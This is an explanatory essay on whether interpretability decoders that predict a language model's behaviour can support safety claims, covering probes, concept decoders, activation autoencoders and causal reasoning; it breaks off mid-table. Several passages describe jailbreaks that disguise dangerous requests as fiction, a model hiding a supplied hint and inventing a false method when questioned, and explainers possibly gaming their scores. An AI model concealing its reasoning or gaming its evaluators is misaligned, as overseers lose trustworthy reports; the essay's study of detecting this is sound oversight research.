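# Is predicting a model's behaviour enough for an interpretability explanation to support safety claims?

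## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Developers train some of its newer tools to read a language model's internal state and predict, often in ordinary English, what the model will do next. Anyone can score these predictions against what the model then does, and some of the scores are high. It is less clear whether a high score can support a claim that the model is safe.

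Suppose a company wants its chatbot to refuse requests for help with building weapons. A decoder reads the model's internal state after the model has processed a request but before it starts to answer. For one request, the decoder outputs "the model is about to refuse because the request is harmful". The company's safety team tests the decoder on 1,000 requests that were not used to train the decoder, and the model does what the decoder predicted on 920 of them. What can the team justifiably claim in its safety report on the basis of this 92% accuracy?

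The example is fictional, but there are similar real ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained classifiers to predict, before a model began its answer, whether it would decline a factual question or answer it wrongly. These refusals concern lack of knowledge rather than danger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added similar classifiers to production versions of its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used a text-producing decoder in its safety audits of two Claude models before releasing them.

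The 92% measures only how often the decoder is right about whether the model refused, which can be checked against the model's actual response. There is no similar check for the reason the decoder gives, "because the request is harmful", so that reason could be wrong every time without changing the score. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes models that internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) concede in *Predictive Concept Decoders* that it is hard to design an experiment that directly tests why a refusal occurred.

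The figure also measures the decoder's accuracy, not the model's safety. A decoder could be right 920 times in 1,000 about a model that gives instructions for making weapons to most people who ask, as long as the decoder predicted that the model would comply. Showing that the model is safe therefore takes several steps beyond showing that the decoder predicts well.

### Activations, probes and concept decoders

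A language model handles text as tokens, which are roughly words and parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer computes something from the lists it receives and adds the result to them, so the list at any layer is the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

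Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models in Kazei's study, is very small by current standards, but it still has 28 layers, with 2,048 numbers per token at each. Nobody can read that many numbers by eye, so researchers train other systems to do it. Those systems are often language models too, so the model whose activations they read is called the subject model.

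The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from activations. To build one for refusals, a researcher runs the subject model on many requests, stores the activations at one layer, and labels each request by whether the model refused. A linear probe then learns one weight for each number in the list and computes

p(refusal) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and w · a is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant b is added to that sum, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the predictions to the labels as closely as possible. Neither training the probe nor using it affects the subject model.

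A concept decoder is a trained system with a richer output: it turns activations into concepts, or into plain-language answers about the subject model. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information" that one can recognise again in a different context. The colour red and the harmfulness of a request are both concepts. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them. Anthropic's tool produces a short text about each activation it reads, and the Predictive Concept Decoder of Huang and colleagues passes everything through a short list of concepts, which researchers call a bottleneck. A system that can output any sentence can also output false ones, and Anthropic warns that its tool's output sometimes includes invented details that appear nowhere in the text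 the model was reading.

Anthropic scores its tool by how closely a second model can rebuild the original activation from the text alone. For probes, and for decoders that answer questions about the subject model, the usual score is held-out accuracy, which is how often the predictions are right on examples that come from the same source as the training examples but were not used in training. Leaving out the training examples guards against a decoder scoring well by memorising its answers. But if the 1,000 test requests come from the same collection as the training requests, the 92% accuracy is established only for that collection.

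Accuracy also has to be compared with what a simple guess would achieve. In Kazei's main set of questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals. A rule that always guessed "wrong answer", without examining the model, would have been right in 73% of those cases. Likewise, if the chatbot in the example refused 900 of the 1,000 requests, always guessing "refusal" would be right 90% of the time, and the decoder would have predicted 20 more requests correctly than that rule.

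The figure also doesn't show which mistakes the decoder made. All 80 errors could be requests where it predicted a refusal but the model complied, which are the most serious errors for a safety team.

### Five claims about one refusal

The team could put any of five claims in its report. They run roughly from weak to strong.

- The prediction claim: someone who can see this layer's activations can predict the refusal.
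- The encoding claim: this layer encodes the harmfulness of the request.
- The interventional claim: changing that concept in the activations changes how often the model refuses.
- The counterfactual claim: on this particular prompt, which the model answered, such a change would have produced a refusal.
- The deployment claim: the model will refuse harmful requests in deployment.

The prediction claim is a weak one. It means only that, on requests like those in the test, activations and refusals go together closely enough for the decoder to score 92%. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, uses the same figure in a separate example, where a linear probe reads positive or negative sentiment from a model's twelfth layer. According to the paper, the 92% score justifies saying that sentiment is linearly decodable from that layer, but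 not that the layer computes sentiment or even that the model represents sentiment there.

The claim that a model encodes something is harder to define, because researchers use "encode" in two ways. Barez and colleagues mean that the information is present, so they list "P is encoded" among the things a probe can establish. For Joshi and colleagues, the model must also use the information, so a successful probe is not enough to show encoding.

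Even in the weaker sense, the claim goes beyond prediction. The information in the layer must be about the harmfulness of the request, not about something that merely accompanies harmfulness in the test set, such as the word "poison" or a hostile tone. A speaker using the stronger sense also claims that the concept affects what the model does, and it is clearer to state that separately.

Verbs like this one often make claims ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Language models did the initial annotation, and the readings were based on what the verbs commonly suggest, regardless of what the writers meant. The result is probably better evidence of ambiguous language than of overclaiming.

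The interventional claim commits the team to the outcome of an experiment. The experimenter changes the activations that supposedly represent harmfulness while the model is running, lets the later layers run as usual, and counts the refusals. A common method is steering, which means adding a chosen direction (a fixed list of numbers) to the activations to change behaviour. The claim is about an average over the prompts and changes the experimenter tried. It can be true whether or not other parts of the network could produce refusals just as well.

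This claim does not follow from the encoding claim in its weaker sense, because later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. Nor does the encoding claim follow from this one, since an intervention that makes the model refuse more often may work without changing its representation of harm. So establishing a higher claim on the list does not always establish the lower ones.

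The counterfactual claim is about a single event. Suppose a user writes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's refusals, and the model supplies the instructions. An investigator concludes that if the activations had represented the harm, the model would have refused this user. An average effect doesn't establish this. If a change raises the refusal rate from 60% to 90%, the model still answers one prompt in ten, and this user's prompt could be one of those.

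Language models are easier to study than hospital patients because an engineer can rerun the same prompt with altered activations. The investigator must still say what makes the second run the same case as the first, including which random choices stay fixed and exactly which activations would have been different if the model had detected the harm. Joshi and colleagues argue that this requires a model of how the network's internal variables depend on one another, which the ability to overwrite activations does not by itself provide.

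Readers of a safety report presumably care most about the deployment claim. It covers requests that nobody has tried yet, including some from people working hard to defeat the refusals. It is also a claim about the model's behaviour, so a high score for the decoder doesn't support it unless the model refuses.

A more modest safety claim is that the decoder will flag when the model is about to comply with a harmful request, in time for someone to step in. This claim doesn't require knowing what causes the behaviour. A decoder that kept predicting correctly in use could serve as an alarm even if nobody knew why it worked, which is the best reason to take prediction seriously as a test. Barez and colleagues similarly include early detection and triage among the appropriate uses of probes, and evaluating a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate ones.

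### Pearl's three levels

The middle of that list follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who classifies questions by the kind of information needed to answer them. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) names three levels, which are association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining how things might have gone). The refusal questions in the table apply his scheme to the chatbot.

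| Level | Pearl's everyday question | The same kind of question about refusals | Notation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | When this layer's activations look like this, how likely is a refusal? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | If an engineer sets these activations to other values, how likely is a refusal? | P(y given do(x)) |
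| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | The model complied with this jailbreak. Would it have refused if these activations had been different? | P(y under x, given that x′ and y′ happened) |

In the first row, P(y given x) is the probability of y among cases where someone observes x, while in the second, P(y given do(x)) is the probability of y when someone makes x happen. The last row is about a case where x′ and y′ happened, and gives the probability that y would have happened in that same case with x in place of x′.

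Pearl uses a shop to illustrate the difference between seeing and doing. Its sales records show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The records alone do not show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers would react to the change and earlier price rises may have happened in different circumstances. Similarly, a file of recorded activations and refusals shows which activations accompany refusals, but not what the model would do if an engineer overwrote them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, the method researchers use to train probes, at the level of association. Moving up a level requires new experiments or assumptions, and a mathematical proof shows that the levels are distinct.

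The prediction claim is that two things occur together in observed data, which makes it an associational claim. The encoding claim, in its weaker sense, adds an interpretation of the pattern in the activations. The deployment claim has no level of its own, since a statement of any of the three kinds can be true of the test requests and false of later ones.

Even at the right level, the evidence may fit more than one answer. An answer is identified when it is the only one that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions. The decoder's 92% score does not identify the effect of changing this layer, because the decoder could reach the same score whether the layer drives the refusals or an earlier layer drives both the refusals and the pattern the decoder reads. Explanations that we cannot tell apart using the available evidence form an equivalence class.

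Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a tool was tested on and the cases it is used on. If the 1,000 test requests for weapons were in plain English, but the chatbot's users disguise theirs as scenes from a novel, the distribution shift affects both the decoder and the model.

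## How concept decoders are trained and scored

Developers have scored concept decoders against web text, the subject model's own answers, another language model's verdict and the activations themselves. These tests measure different things, so what a high score shows depends on what the decoder had to get right. One decoder may be scored in several of these ways.

### Sixteen concepts per token

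Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce built the Predictive Concept Decoder from an encoder, which produces the short list of concepts, and a decoder, which answers questions using only that list. Their subject model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The encoder takes the subject model's activations from layer 15, where each token is represented by 4,096 numbers.

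The encoder holds 32,768 concepts. Each concept is a direction, meaning a list of 4,096 weights, and the encoder scores it with the same kind of weighted sum that a linear probe uses. It keeps the 16 highest scores, sets all the others to zero, and converts what remains back into a list of 4,096 numbers:

a′ = R · TopK(E · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations for one token, E holds the weights of all the concepts, and b holds one constant per concept. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, with k = 16. The last step, re-embedding, uses R, which holds one learned list of numbers for each concept. Its result, a′, is the sum of the 16 selected lists, each multiplied by its concept's score.

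The encoder repeats this for every token. For a passage of 16 tokens, it can pass on up to 256 concept scores, which is still a long list, though much shorter than the 65,536 activations it started from.

The decoder is a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the re-embedded concepts as if they were words, followed by a question in ordinary text, and writes an answer. It never receives the original activations, so any information it uses from them has to come through the 16 concepts. Huang and colleagues withhold the question from the encoder so that it has to learn concepts that help with many questions.

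Nobody has a large collection of correct answers to questions about what a language model is representing. Most of the training therefore uses FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The researchers cut a passage into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens each. The subject model processes the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations on the middle piece, and the decoder has to predict the final piece one token at a time. Training makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

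L = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, a′)

Here sₜ is the t-th token of the final piece, and p is the probability that the decoder gave it, based on the earlier tokens of that piece and the compressed activations. A correct token that the decoder gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The decoder doesn't receive the text of the first two pieces, so it has to predict the start of the final piece from the concepts alone. The encoder and decoder train together, which pushes the encoder towards concepts that the decoder can use.

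Without a correction for unused concepts, nearly a third of the concepts in a run on 72 million tokens stopped appearing in the top 16 for any token. Huang and colleagues added a loss term that nudges unused concepts towards activations they nearly match, which kept over 90% of the dictionary in use.

After this pretraining, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user. The questions come from SynthSys, a dataset covering 80 user attributes such as employment and marital status. In one example, a system message (text the developer places before the conversation) states that the user is a woman, and the user then asks what might help with brain fog. The decoder receives concepts only from the user's message and must pick the gender the assistant assumes. SynthSys keeps a conversation only if the subject model's answers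 to several questions fit the attribute, so these labels do depend on how the subject model behaved.

### Decoders without a bottleneck

The Predictive Concept Decoder builds on an older design that passes activations directly to the decoder. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave the name LatentQA to the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language. They finetuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. According to Barez and colleagues, a commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the subject model some trait, such as a persona, and also writes the questions and answers about that trait. The answers are known because they follow from the prompt.

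Karvonen and colleagues train their activation oracles on the same questions, along with yes/no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and a prediction task. In the prediction task, the oracle receives the activations of some tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after them. Researchers can produce these examples in any quantity from ordinary text. The full mixture has about a million examples. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a general tool, so they tested the oracles on tasks very different from the training tasks, including finding words that other researchers had trained models not to reveal.

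In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that many LatentQA questions concern details of a complicated prompt that may be hard to retrieve from the activations, so a decoder trained on them may learn to guess. They replaced the dataset with questions about reasoning that the subject model had not yet written out at the point where they took the activations. This raised the score on their own benchmark, where guessing scores 0, from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest single gain in their study.

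### What "predicting behaviour" means

Huang and colleagues describe their method as training assistants to predict model behaviour. In pretraining, however, the target is the text that came next on the web page. Llama did not write that text and might have continued the passage differently.

Developers train language models to predict text of this kind, so the real continuation will often be one to which the subject model also gives a high probability. Huang and colleagues also tried a more direct target, training the decoder to match the subject model's probabilities for each possible next token. They expected this to help, but the decoder did slightly worse, and their measures of concept interpretability levelled off earlier.

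The two targets still differ wherever the subject model departs from ordinary text, and those are often the cases that matter for safety. Web pages seldom show a chatbot refusing a request, or being persuaded to comply after refusing. Training on web text rewards the encoder for passing on whatever helps to continue a web page, including a lot of information about topic, genre and the last few words. Bauer and colleagues make this objection to the similar task in activation oracle training. They argue that to predict the next tokens of existing text, a decoder needs to know the earlier text, but not necessarily what the model is computing.

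They also tested how much it matters. When they switched that task from web text to text the subject model had generated, the benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.274. The objection seems right in principle, but fixing the problem brought only a small improvement in this experiment. Both kinds of text may mostly teach the decoder to recover a passage's content from activations.

So we can learn little from the pretraining loss about whether a decoder can predict what its subject model will do. The evidence has to come from the later tests.

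### What the decoder got right

Huang and colleagues came closest to an ordinary held-out test with the SynthSys questions, training the decoder on 78 of the 80 attributes and testing it on the other two, gender and age. This is harder than testing on new conversations about familiar attributes. The Predictive Concept Decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received all the activations when it had at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, but worse when it had less. A version whose concepts came from a separately trained dictionary also did poorly, so the bottleneck reduced performance only slightly on this task if the encoder and decoder were trained together, but not otherwise.

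They then ran three case studies on unusual behaviour. In each, GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, judged the decoder's answers.

| Case study | Cases | Question to the decoder | What counted as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 50 dangerous requests, each in three disguises | What is the assistant thinking about? | The answer names the dangerous action |
| Secret hints | 50 questions about large prime numbers, with the answer slipped into the prompt | Is the assistant using a shortcut? | The answer reveals the hint |
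| Injected concepts | 58 concepts, added to the activations on the message "Hi." | Is the assistant thinking about a specific concept? | The answer mentions the concept |

For the jailbreaks, Huang and colleagues sampled responses until one contained the dangerous instructions, and dropped the few requests where ten attempts failed. The decoder received activations from the prompt but not from the response. When the disguise was a fictional scene wrapped around the request, the 16-concept decoder named the dangerous action 50% of the time, and every other method scored below 30%. One of those methods was to ask the subject model what it had done, but it often failed to identify the action even when given the transcript. All methods were sensitive to wording, so the researchers tried three phrasings and reported the best one for each method and disguise.

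The 50% is a hit rate measured only on successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the decoder would report a dangerous topic when the request was harmless. A team that wanted to use the decoder as an alarm would need both figures. Naming the topic is also different from predicting whether the model will comply, because a decoder could report "how to build a bomb" just as often for requests the model refuses.

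In the hint study, the researchers asked Llama for the nth prime, with n between 9,950 and 9,999, gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut", and told it to pretend it had worked the answer out. Llama couldn't answer these questions without the hint. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation method. The decoders revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. But the hint was in the prompt, so a decoder could pass this test by recovering the prompt's text from the activations.

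In the injected-concept test, the decoder can't infer the concept from the text. To get a direction for a concept such as "trumpets", the researchers subtracted the activations on a neutral sentence from those on a similar sentence that hinted at the concept. They added the result to the subject model's activations on the message "Hi.", which contains no clue. The Predictive Concept Decoder named the concept much more often than either the LatentQA decoder or the subject model, although it had never been trained on altered activations. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the decoder can report something in the activations that isn't in the text. But the researchers inserted these concepts, which may be easier to read than those the model produces by itself.

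#### Where the bottleneck hurts

The bottleneck lets an investigator trace each of the decoder's answers to a few concepts, but on some tasks it loses information that the decoder needs. For the most complicated of the three jailbreak disguises, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the success rate, even though the decoder had never trained on uncompressed activations. The version without a bottleneck was also the best at revealing hints, with LatentQA a close second. The 16-concept version revealed a meaningful number of hints only after 72 million tokens of pretraining.

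Among intermediate settings, letting 32 concepts through instead of 16 improved the jailbreak results, but 64 sometimes made them worse, presumably because the decoder's input then differed too much from its training data. On tasks like these, a safety team may still have to choose between the decoder that predicts best and the one whose answers it can check.

More pretraining narrowed the gap on several tasks, but some measures levelled off between 72 and 144 million tokens. Huang and colleagues used the 72-million-token version for their case studies. To find the cause of the plateau, they compared their encoder with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of concepts by rebuilding activations from a few concepts at a time. Ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active concepts kept improving and overtook the Predictive Concept Decoder on interpretability. Autoencoders trained to preserve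 the subject model's output instead of its activations showed the same plateau as the encoder.

They suggest that predicting outputs may be too easy a task. If they are right, an encoder could score well on prediction while leaving out much of what the activations contain, because training would not push it to learn more than the predictions require.

### Rebuilding activations from text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder has a different target, the activation itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that doesn't require researchers to know the right answer for each training example. They use two language models, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives a single activation (the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer)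 and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original activation from that text alone.

The loss is the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The original activation is h, the verbaliser's text is z, and AR(z) is what the reconstructor makes of the text. The double bars with the square mean that one subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. E is the average over many activations and texts. Since a raw error is hard to interpret, the researchers report the variance explained:

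variance explained = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error of a baseline reconstructor that outputs the mean regardless of the text. If the baseline has an average error of 0.5 and the real reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

In each training step, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to match the original activation more closely. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

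This training can't begin with an untrained verbaliser. A language model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input, so the verbaliser would write nonsense. The researchers therefore first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages cut off at random points and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cutoff. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. The variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this supervised stage, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

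Claude Opus 4.5 had no access to the activations, so the verbaliser starts by imitating one model's guesses about what would be important to another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The finished tool keeps at least the style of those guesses, since it still writes in short paragraphs with topic headings, as Claude did.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled even as the score, variance explained, went up. The versions the researchers kept also had a penalty during training to keep the verbaliser's language from drifting. To check these versions for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor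 relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the tool did not invent details noticeably less often as training went on.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations recover facts they could establish independently, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved over training, in some cases modestly. The tool for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. That tool explained less variance than the tools for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of the five tests. The subject models differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but it is a reason not to treat variance explained as a measure of how informative an explanation is.

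Another limitation is that squared error weights each feature of the activations by how much it varies, not by how much it affects the model's behaviour. If 0.7 of the variance is explained, the remaining 0.3 could be irrelevant detail, or it could include the part that determines whether the model refuses.

### Scoring the labels

Each of the Predictive Concept Decoder's 32,768 concepts is a direction, which the decoder uses without receiving a description of it. A separate automated pipeline labels each concept for human readers. An investigator who traces an answer back to its concepts therefore reads these labels, and researchers evaluate the labels by prediction too.

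The usual method, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023, has one language model write an explanation and another use it to simulate the concept. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a typical version:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record how active the concept is on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity, and ask it to suggest what the concept responds to.
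3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 with ten other fragments, five highly active and five random, and ask it to predict the activity on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

The correlation is Pearson's r:

r = Σ(a − ā)(â − m) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(â − m)² )

The actual activity on a token is a, with mean ā, and the predicted activity is â, with mean m. This auto-interpretability score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the actual activity, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Huang and colleagues report the average score over 400 randomly chosen concepts.

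Two variants give the scorer a simpler task. In detection, the scorer receives whole passages and identifies which ones activate the concept. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. Detection treats the explanation as a classifier, so its accuracy depends on the population of texts, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) points out. For example, an explanation that is accurate on web pages may be inaccurate on jailbreak prompts.

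A high score doesn't always come from the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing results for GPT-2 small, an old and very small model. The software that built the test had put an average of 3.6 marks on passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 on passages where it was active. A rule that counted marks, and was given the number on inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838.

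The explanations in Chen's study do carry information. On passages without such cues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it received the right explanation, and 0.013 when it received another feature's explanation. Chen also found no evidence that the cues had put features in the wrong order. The study covered four pipelines but not the one that Huang and colleagues used, so it's unclear whether Huang and colleagues' scores have a similar problem.

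The scores of individual labels are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varying one choice at a time. For simulation scores on a small model, the random draw of example passages accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of dictionary for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so an average over 400 concepts is fairly informative about a dictionary. But a safety team that traces a worrying answer to three or four concepts needs those particular labels to be right.

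In the injected-concept study, one of the dictionary concepts closest to "Fibonacci" had a label about array-like structures and measurements, which GPT-5-mini judged unrelated. Yet in one of the sampled answers, the decoder correctly described the Fibonacci sequence and its link to the golden ratio. Either other concepts carried the information, or this concept's direction represents more than its label describes. In both cases, someone reading only that label would have missed the connection to Fibonacci.

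#### Simulatability

Another way to score an explanation is to ask whether it helps someone predict the model. This property is simulatability, and Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, automated the test for explanations made of concepts. One of their tasks uses a classifier that reads short biographies and predicts occupations. The person or system trying to predict the classifier first gets a description of the task, and possibly an overview of which concepts matter for which occupation. It then studies some biographies along with the classifier's predictions, which may come with explanations. Finally it has to predict the classifier's output on new biographies. The score is the share of new cases x for which

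Ψ(x) = f(x)

where f(x) is the classifier's output and Ψ(x) is the guess. Human studies of this kind are expensive, so Poché and colleagues used language models in place of people, which let them run more than 24,000 experimental settings. They consider this an approximation to human studies and not a replacement.

A prediction test exposes a serious defect that measures of the concepts alone can miss, which is that an explanation can be accurate in some technical sense without helping its reader anticipate the model. In one example, a standard mathematical technique for extracting concepts did better on several such measures, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier.

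In a simulatability test, the predictor gets no explanations for the final test cases, because an explanation of a particular case could give away the answer. To do well, it must have learned something from earlier cases that applies to new ones. Tests of concept decoders have no such rule, and the decoder receives the activations for the very case it has to predict. This suits an alarm, which is meant to pick up information about the current case. But a decoder can score well by detecting an internal signal that the answer is already settled, without capturing what leads the model to one answer or another.

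### "Competence implies understanding"

Huang and colleagues argue that interpretability tasks often have outcomes anyone can verify. They write that an assistant's "competence implies understanding", meaning that an assistant that succeeds at such a task must have learned something true about the model's internal structure.

In *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding*, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the paper and a co-founder of Transluce, makes the broader case for specialised oversight assistants. People currently oversee AI systems mostly by hand, and as the systems improve, their errors become harder to spot. Steinhardt argues that general-purpose chatbots won't solve this problem in time, because they will be superhuman overseers only once AI is superhuman in general. He wants to train specialised assistants on very large amounts of oversight data, much as developers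 did to make models good at mathematics and coding.

This requires an automatic way of scoring answers. Steinhardt's central claim is that most oversight tasks have one, because their answers are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. For example, it is hard to find situations in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program, but easy to confirm one once it is found. Labelling concepts works the same way, since anyone can compare the activity a label predicts with the actual activity. Transluce used this comparison as a score to train a small explainer, based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, that outperformed GPT-4. Steinhardt takes this as evidence that oversight can improve without more capable general models.

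This is a strong argument for training on prediction. Human intuitions about what a network is doing are a poor guide, and a score that depends on the network's real activations or behaviour will expose many explanations that merely sound good. The argument holds even if the score is imperfect. A reader asked Steinhardt whether the explainer might have learned to game its score, and he replied that this was probably happening to some extent, since a label can be worded to suit the simulator. Labels with higher scores still did better in spot checks by hand.

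It is unclear how much "something true" covers. Just before making the claim, Huang and colleagues give two examples of what future assistants might do. One would switch off neurons to change a described behaviour, and the other would transplant part of the activations to transfer a trait. An assistant that did these things reliably would need information about what happens when someone changes the model. Success at continuing web text from 16 concepts per token implies only that the concepts carry information about the text that comes next.

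Steinhardt divides oversight questions into what happened, what could have happened and why it happened, and places LatentQA under "what" and Predictive Concept Decoders under "why". To test claims that X causes Y, Steinhardt proposes varying X, checking that Y changes as predicted, and designing experiments that could favour rival explanations. The training of the Predictive Concept Decoder includes no such step. Its loss depends only on activations and text as they occurred together, so by Steinhardt's standard the decoder's answers to "why" questions are hypotheses that still need testing.

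## Why statisticians separate prediction from explanation

Statisticians were arguing about whether a model that predicts well must be right long before anyone trained a decoder to read a language model. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, describes how researchers in economics, ecology and other fields fitted a model to test a theory, found that it fitted their data well, and wrongly concluded that it would predict well. A safety team might make the opposite mistake and conclude that an explanation is right because it predicts well. Shmueli argues that explaining and predicting are different, and that researchers have to assess them separately.

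### Two uses for one equation

Theories are usually about constructs, abstractions such as health, trust or anger that nobody can measure directly. A theory holds that one construct causes another through some function F. The researcher can only measure stand-ins for the constructs, X and Y, and relate them with a statistical model f. In explanatory modelling, f should match F as closely as possible, because the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the theory. In predictive modelling, the researcher cares about X and Y themselves and uses f to predict new values of Y.

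Whether a study aims to explain or predict affects which variables belong in the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether having health insurance makes people see a doctor more often. People's health affects both their insurance status and how often they see a doctor, so a study that omits health will give a biased estimate of the effect of insurance. A researcher who only wants to forecast the number of visits can use any variable that correlates with visits, whatever its causal role, as long as it is available in time. In Shmueli's example, the barrel may help explain a wine's quality but is useless for a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine.

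The two kinds of modeller also check their work differently. An explanatory modeller checks whether f represents the theory well and fits the data, then reports statistical significance and R². R² is the share of the variation in Y that the model accounts for in the data used to fit it. A predictive modeller holds back some of the data and reports the model's errors on it. Medical researchers often keep smoking in a model even when its coefficient isn't significant, because they have good reasons to think it matters. Removing a variable can reduce prediction error even when its coefficient is significant.

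Shmueli illustrates the predictive approach with Netflix's 2006 contest, which offered $1 million for predicting users' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than the company's own system. A team from AT&T found that knowing which films a person had chosen to rate helped its predictions, regardless of the ratings. Details such as actors and directors explained some of the users' behaviour but did not improve the team's best models. Anyone trying to explain why people like certain films would need those details.

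By these criteria, a concept decoder is a predictive model. Its developers fit its weights to data without a theory of refusals, then score it on new cases. But an output like "the model is about to refuse because the request is harmful" reads like the conclusion of an explanatory study, since it names a construct and a cause. The social scientists in Shmueli's account also rely mostly on associations, and they justify their causal conclusions with a theory they stated beforehand. That justification is weak if the theory is wrong, but the decoder's causal claim has no prior theory to support it.

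### How a wrong model can predict better

Even with the right variables in hand, the model that predicts best may not be the true one. To see why, suppose that Y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true average outcome for a case with measurements x, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². A researcher estimates f from a sample and gets f̂. Another sample would have given a different f̂, so let E f̂(x) be the average estimate over all the samples the researcher might have drawn. The error on a new case then has three parts:

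Y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − E f̂(x)] + [E f̂(x) − f̂(x)]

Now square both sides and take the average. The noise in the new case is unrelated to the sample, the middle bracket is a fixed number, and the last bracket averages zero, so all the cross terms vanish. This leaves

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − E f̂(x)]² + E[f̂(x) − E f̂(x)]²

Expected prediction error is the sum of noise, squared bias and estimation variance. No model can remove the noise. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many samples, and it comes from giving the model the wrong form. Estimation variance comes from having only one limited sample. An explanatory researcher tries above all to avoid bias, while a forecaster tries only to reduce the total error and will accept some bias if that lowers variance by more.

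Suppose the true model is

Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

with noise variance 1 and β₂ = 0.1, so that x₂ has a real but small effect. The researcher has 20 observations, and the two predictors are uncorrelated and standardised (each has mean 0 and variance 1). Least squares, the usual way to fit such a model, estimates each coefficient with a variance of σ²/n = 1/20 = 0.05. Since x² averages 1 over new cases, each coefficient the researcher estimates adds 0.05 to the variance of the predictions.

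Leaving out x₂ saves that 0.05. It also creates a bias of β₂x₂, whose square averages 0.1² = 0.01.

| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Estimation variance | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ and x₂ (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
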